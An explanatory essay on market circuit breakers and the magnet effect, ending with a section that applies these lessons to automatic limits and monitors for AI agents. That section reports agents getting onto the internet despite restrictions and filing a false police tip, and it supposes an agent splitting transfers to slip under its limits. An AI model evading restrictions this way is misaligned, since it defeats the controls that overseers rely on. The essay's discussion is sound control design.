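Price bands seem to have reduced extreme price swings, although the evidence depends partly on the method. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites an analysis in which SEC economists compared the bands with the simpler single-stock pauses they replaced. Some methods showed a drop in brief, extraordinary volatility under the bands. Exchanges also had to cancel fewer trades.

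The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015. Prices dropped sharply at the opening, and the bands set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three halts each. Most of these products were funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Many of the shares the funds held had not yet started trading, partly because of other safeguards, so it was hard to tell what the funds were worth. About a fifth of exchange-traded funds lost 20 per cent or more, though most prices had recovered by midday.

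In response, the exchanges now let a paused share resume trading only after its main exchange holds an auction, which gathers buyers and sellers to set one price. They also corrected how the bands are calculated, because the old method had caused pauses at the wrong prices.

The market-wide circuit breakers had their main test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. On 16 March this happened one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the system halted more than 9,000 securities as intended. At the futures exchange, however, staff learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during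 the four delays.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system. They also could not observe what would have happened without a halt. On all four days, the index fell further after trading resumed, reaching lows 8 to 12 per cent below the previous close.

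*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group and found mixed effects. Volatility and trading costs rose just after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. MIT finance professor Hui Chen questioned whether so many halts were necessary when the pandemic had given investors good reason to sell, according to MIT Sloan.

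### When a halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker can speed up the fall it is meant to slow, because traders who expect the market to close hurry to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. In the model with a breaker, prices become much more volatile as they near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also found support for this in market data.

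China's regulator appears to have run into this problem almost immediately. Its circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016). It closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January the index fell by 5 per cent soon after the opening, and the fall reached 7 per cent one minute after trading resumed, DW reported.

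The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. It said the thresholds had attracted sellers, though it did not consider the breaker the main cause of the slump, according to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. Analysts cited in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the thresholds were too low and too close together. A later study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

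The United States had made much the same mistake in 1997. On 27 October, trading stopped for 30 minutes when the Dow was down about 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed for 24 minutes, then closed for the day with the index down about 7 per cent. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent the following April, then lowered them to the present levels after the Flash Crash.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the current US thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent. It reasoned that on each day trading halted in March 2020, the index fell further after the halt but settled before reaching 13 per cent. This doesn't rule out the effect, because traders might still have sold faster just before the index reached 7 per cent. But the gap of six percentage points between these thresholds leaves more room for prices to settle than China's gap of two.

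### Automatic controls for AI

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents that trade could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted the same way to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). She also doubted that people could realistically oversee every action an agent takes, Computer Weekly reported.

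The case for automatic controls extends beyond trading, since the intrusion at Hugging Face also moved too fast for a 24-hour reporting deadline. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have an off switch, but an off switch also needs either an automatic trigger or a clear rule about when to use it. Knight's staff could have disconnected their system, but for 45 minutes they didn't.

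In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod accepts the comparison with finance but argues that AI doesn't need a literal circuit breaker. The lesson is to put operational controls in place before a failure. On this view, the market access rule is a better model than a trading halt. A developer could limit how much money an agent spends, which systems it can contact and how many messages it sends, and software outside the agent could block anything beyond those limits.

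Such a limit might have stopped the German wiki incident early. In their busiest week there, OpenAI's agents averaged about 77 edits an hour, so a cap of 20 an hour would have slowed them almost at once. But Anthropic's false police tip was a single form, so no cap on volume would have prevented it. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented it, but would also keep an agent from booking a train ticket.

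Unlike a share price subject to a price band, an AI agent can look for ways around its limits. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet despite restrictions meant to keep them off it. Traders change their behaviour near a threshold, as the magnet effect suggests, and a capable agent might do so more deliberately, for instance by splitting a large transfer into many small ones. The limits therefore have to be kept where the agent cannot change them, and developers need to test them against models that are trying to get past them.

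Harm is harder to measure for automatic AI shutdowns than for trading halts. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 is easy to measure and is itself part of the harm, whereas a monitor that looks for deception or hacking in an AI agent's activity has to infer harm from uncertain signs. Suppose one task in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous tasks but also stops one harmless task in 1,000. It would stop about 100 harmless tasks for each dangerous one. That may be acceptable if a stop means a short delay for one user, but not if it shuts down a model that thousands of companies use.

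Halting an AI system can itself do damage. Investors are used to waiting because stock markets close every night, and they still own the same shares after a 15-minute halt. But a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages may have nobody ready to take over, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. As with price bands, the response could start small, by cutting one agent's access to outside systems and saving its work, with a wider shutdown only if the problem continued.

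Mistakes by AI may be harder to reverse than mistakes in trading. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash within hours, but the theft of a model's weights can't be undone. This justifies a lower threshold for automatically halting actions with permanent effects, even if it causes more false alarms.

Thresholds for trading halts took decades to set and were tested in real crashes. AI developers have no comparable record. They could begin by running a trigger without letting it stop anything, then count how often a stop would have been justified. A developer that chose its own threshold might set it too high to interrupt its work, so a regulator or outside auditor would need to review the choice. Once the trigger was live, the logs would record the exact time of each stop, and a law could start the reporting deadline then instead of when the company decides that something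 serious has happened.
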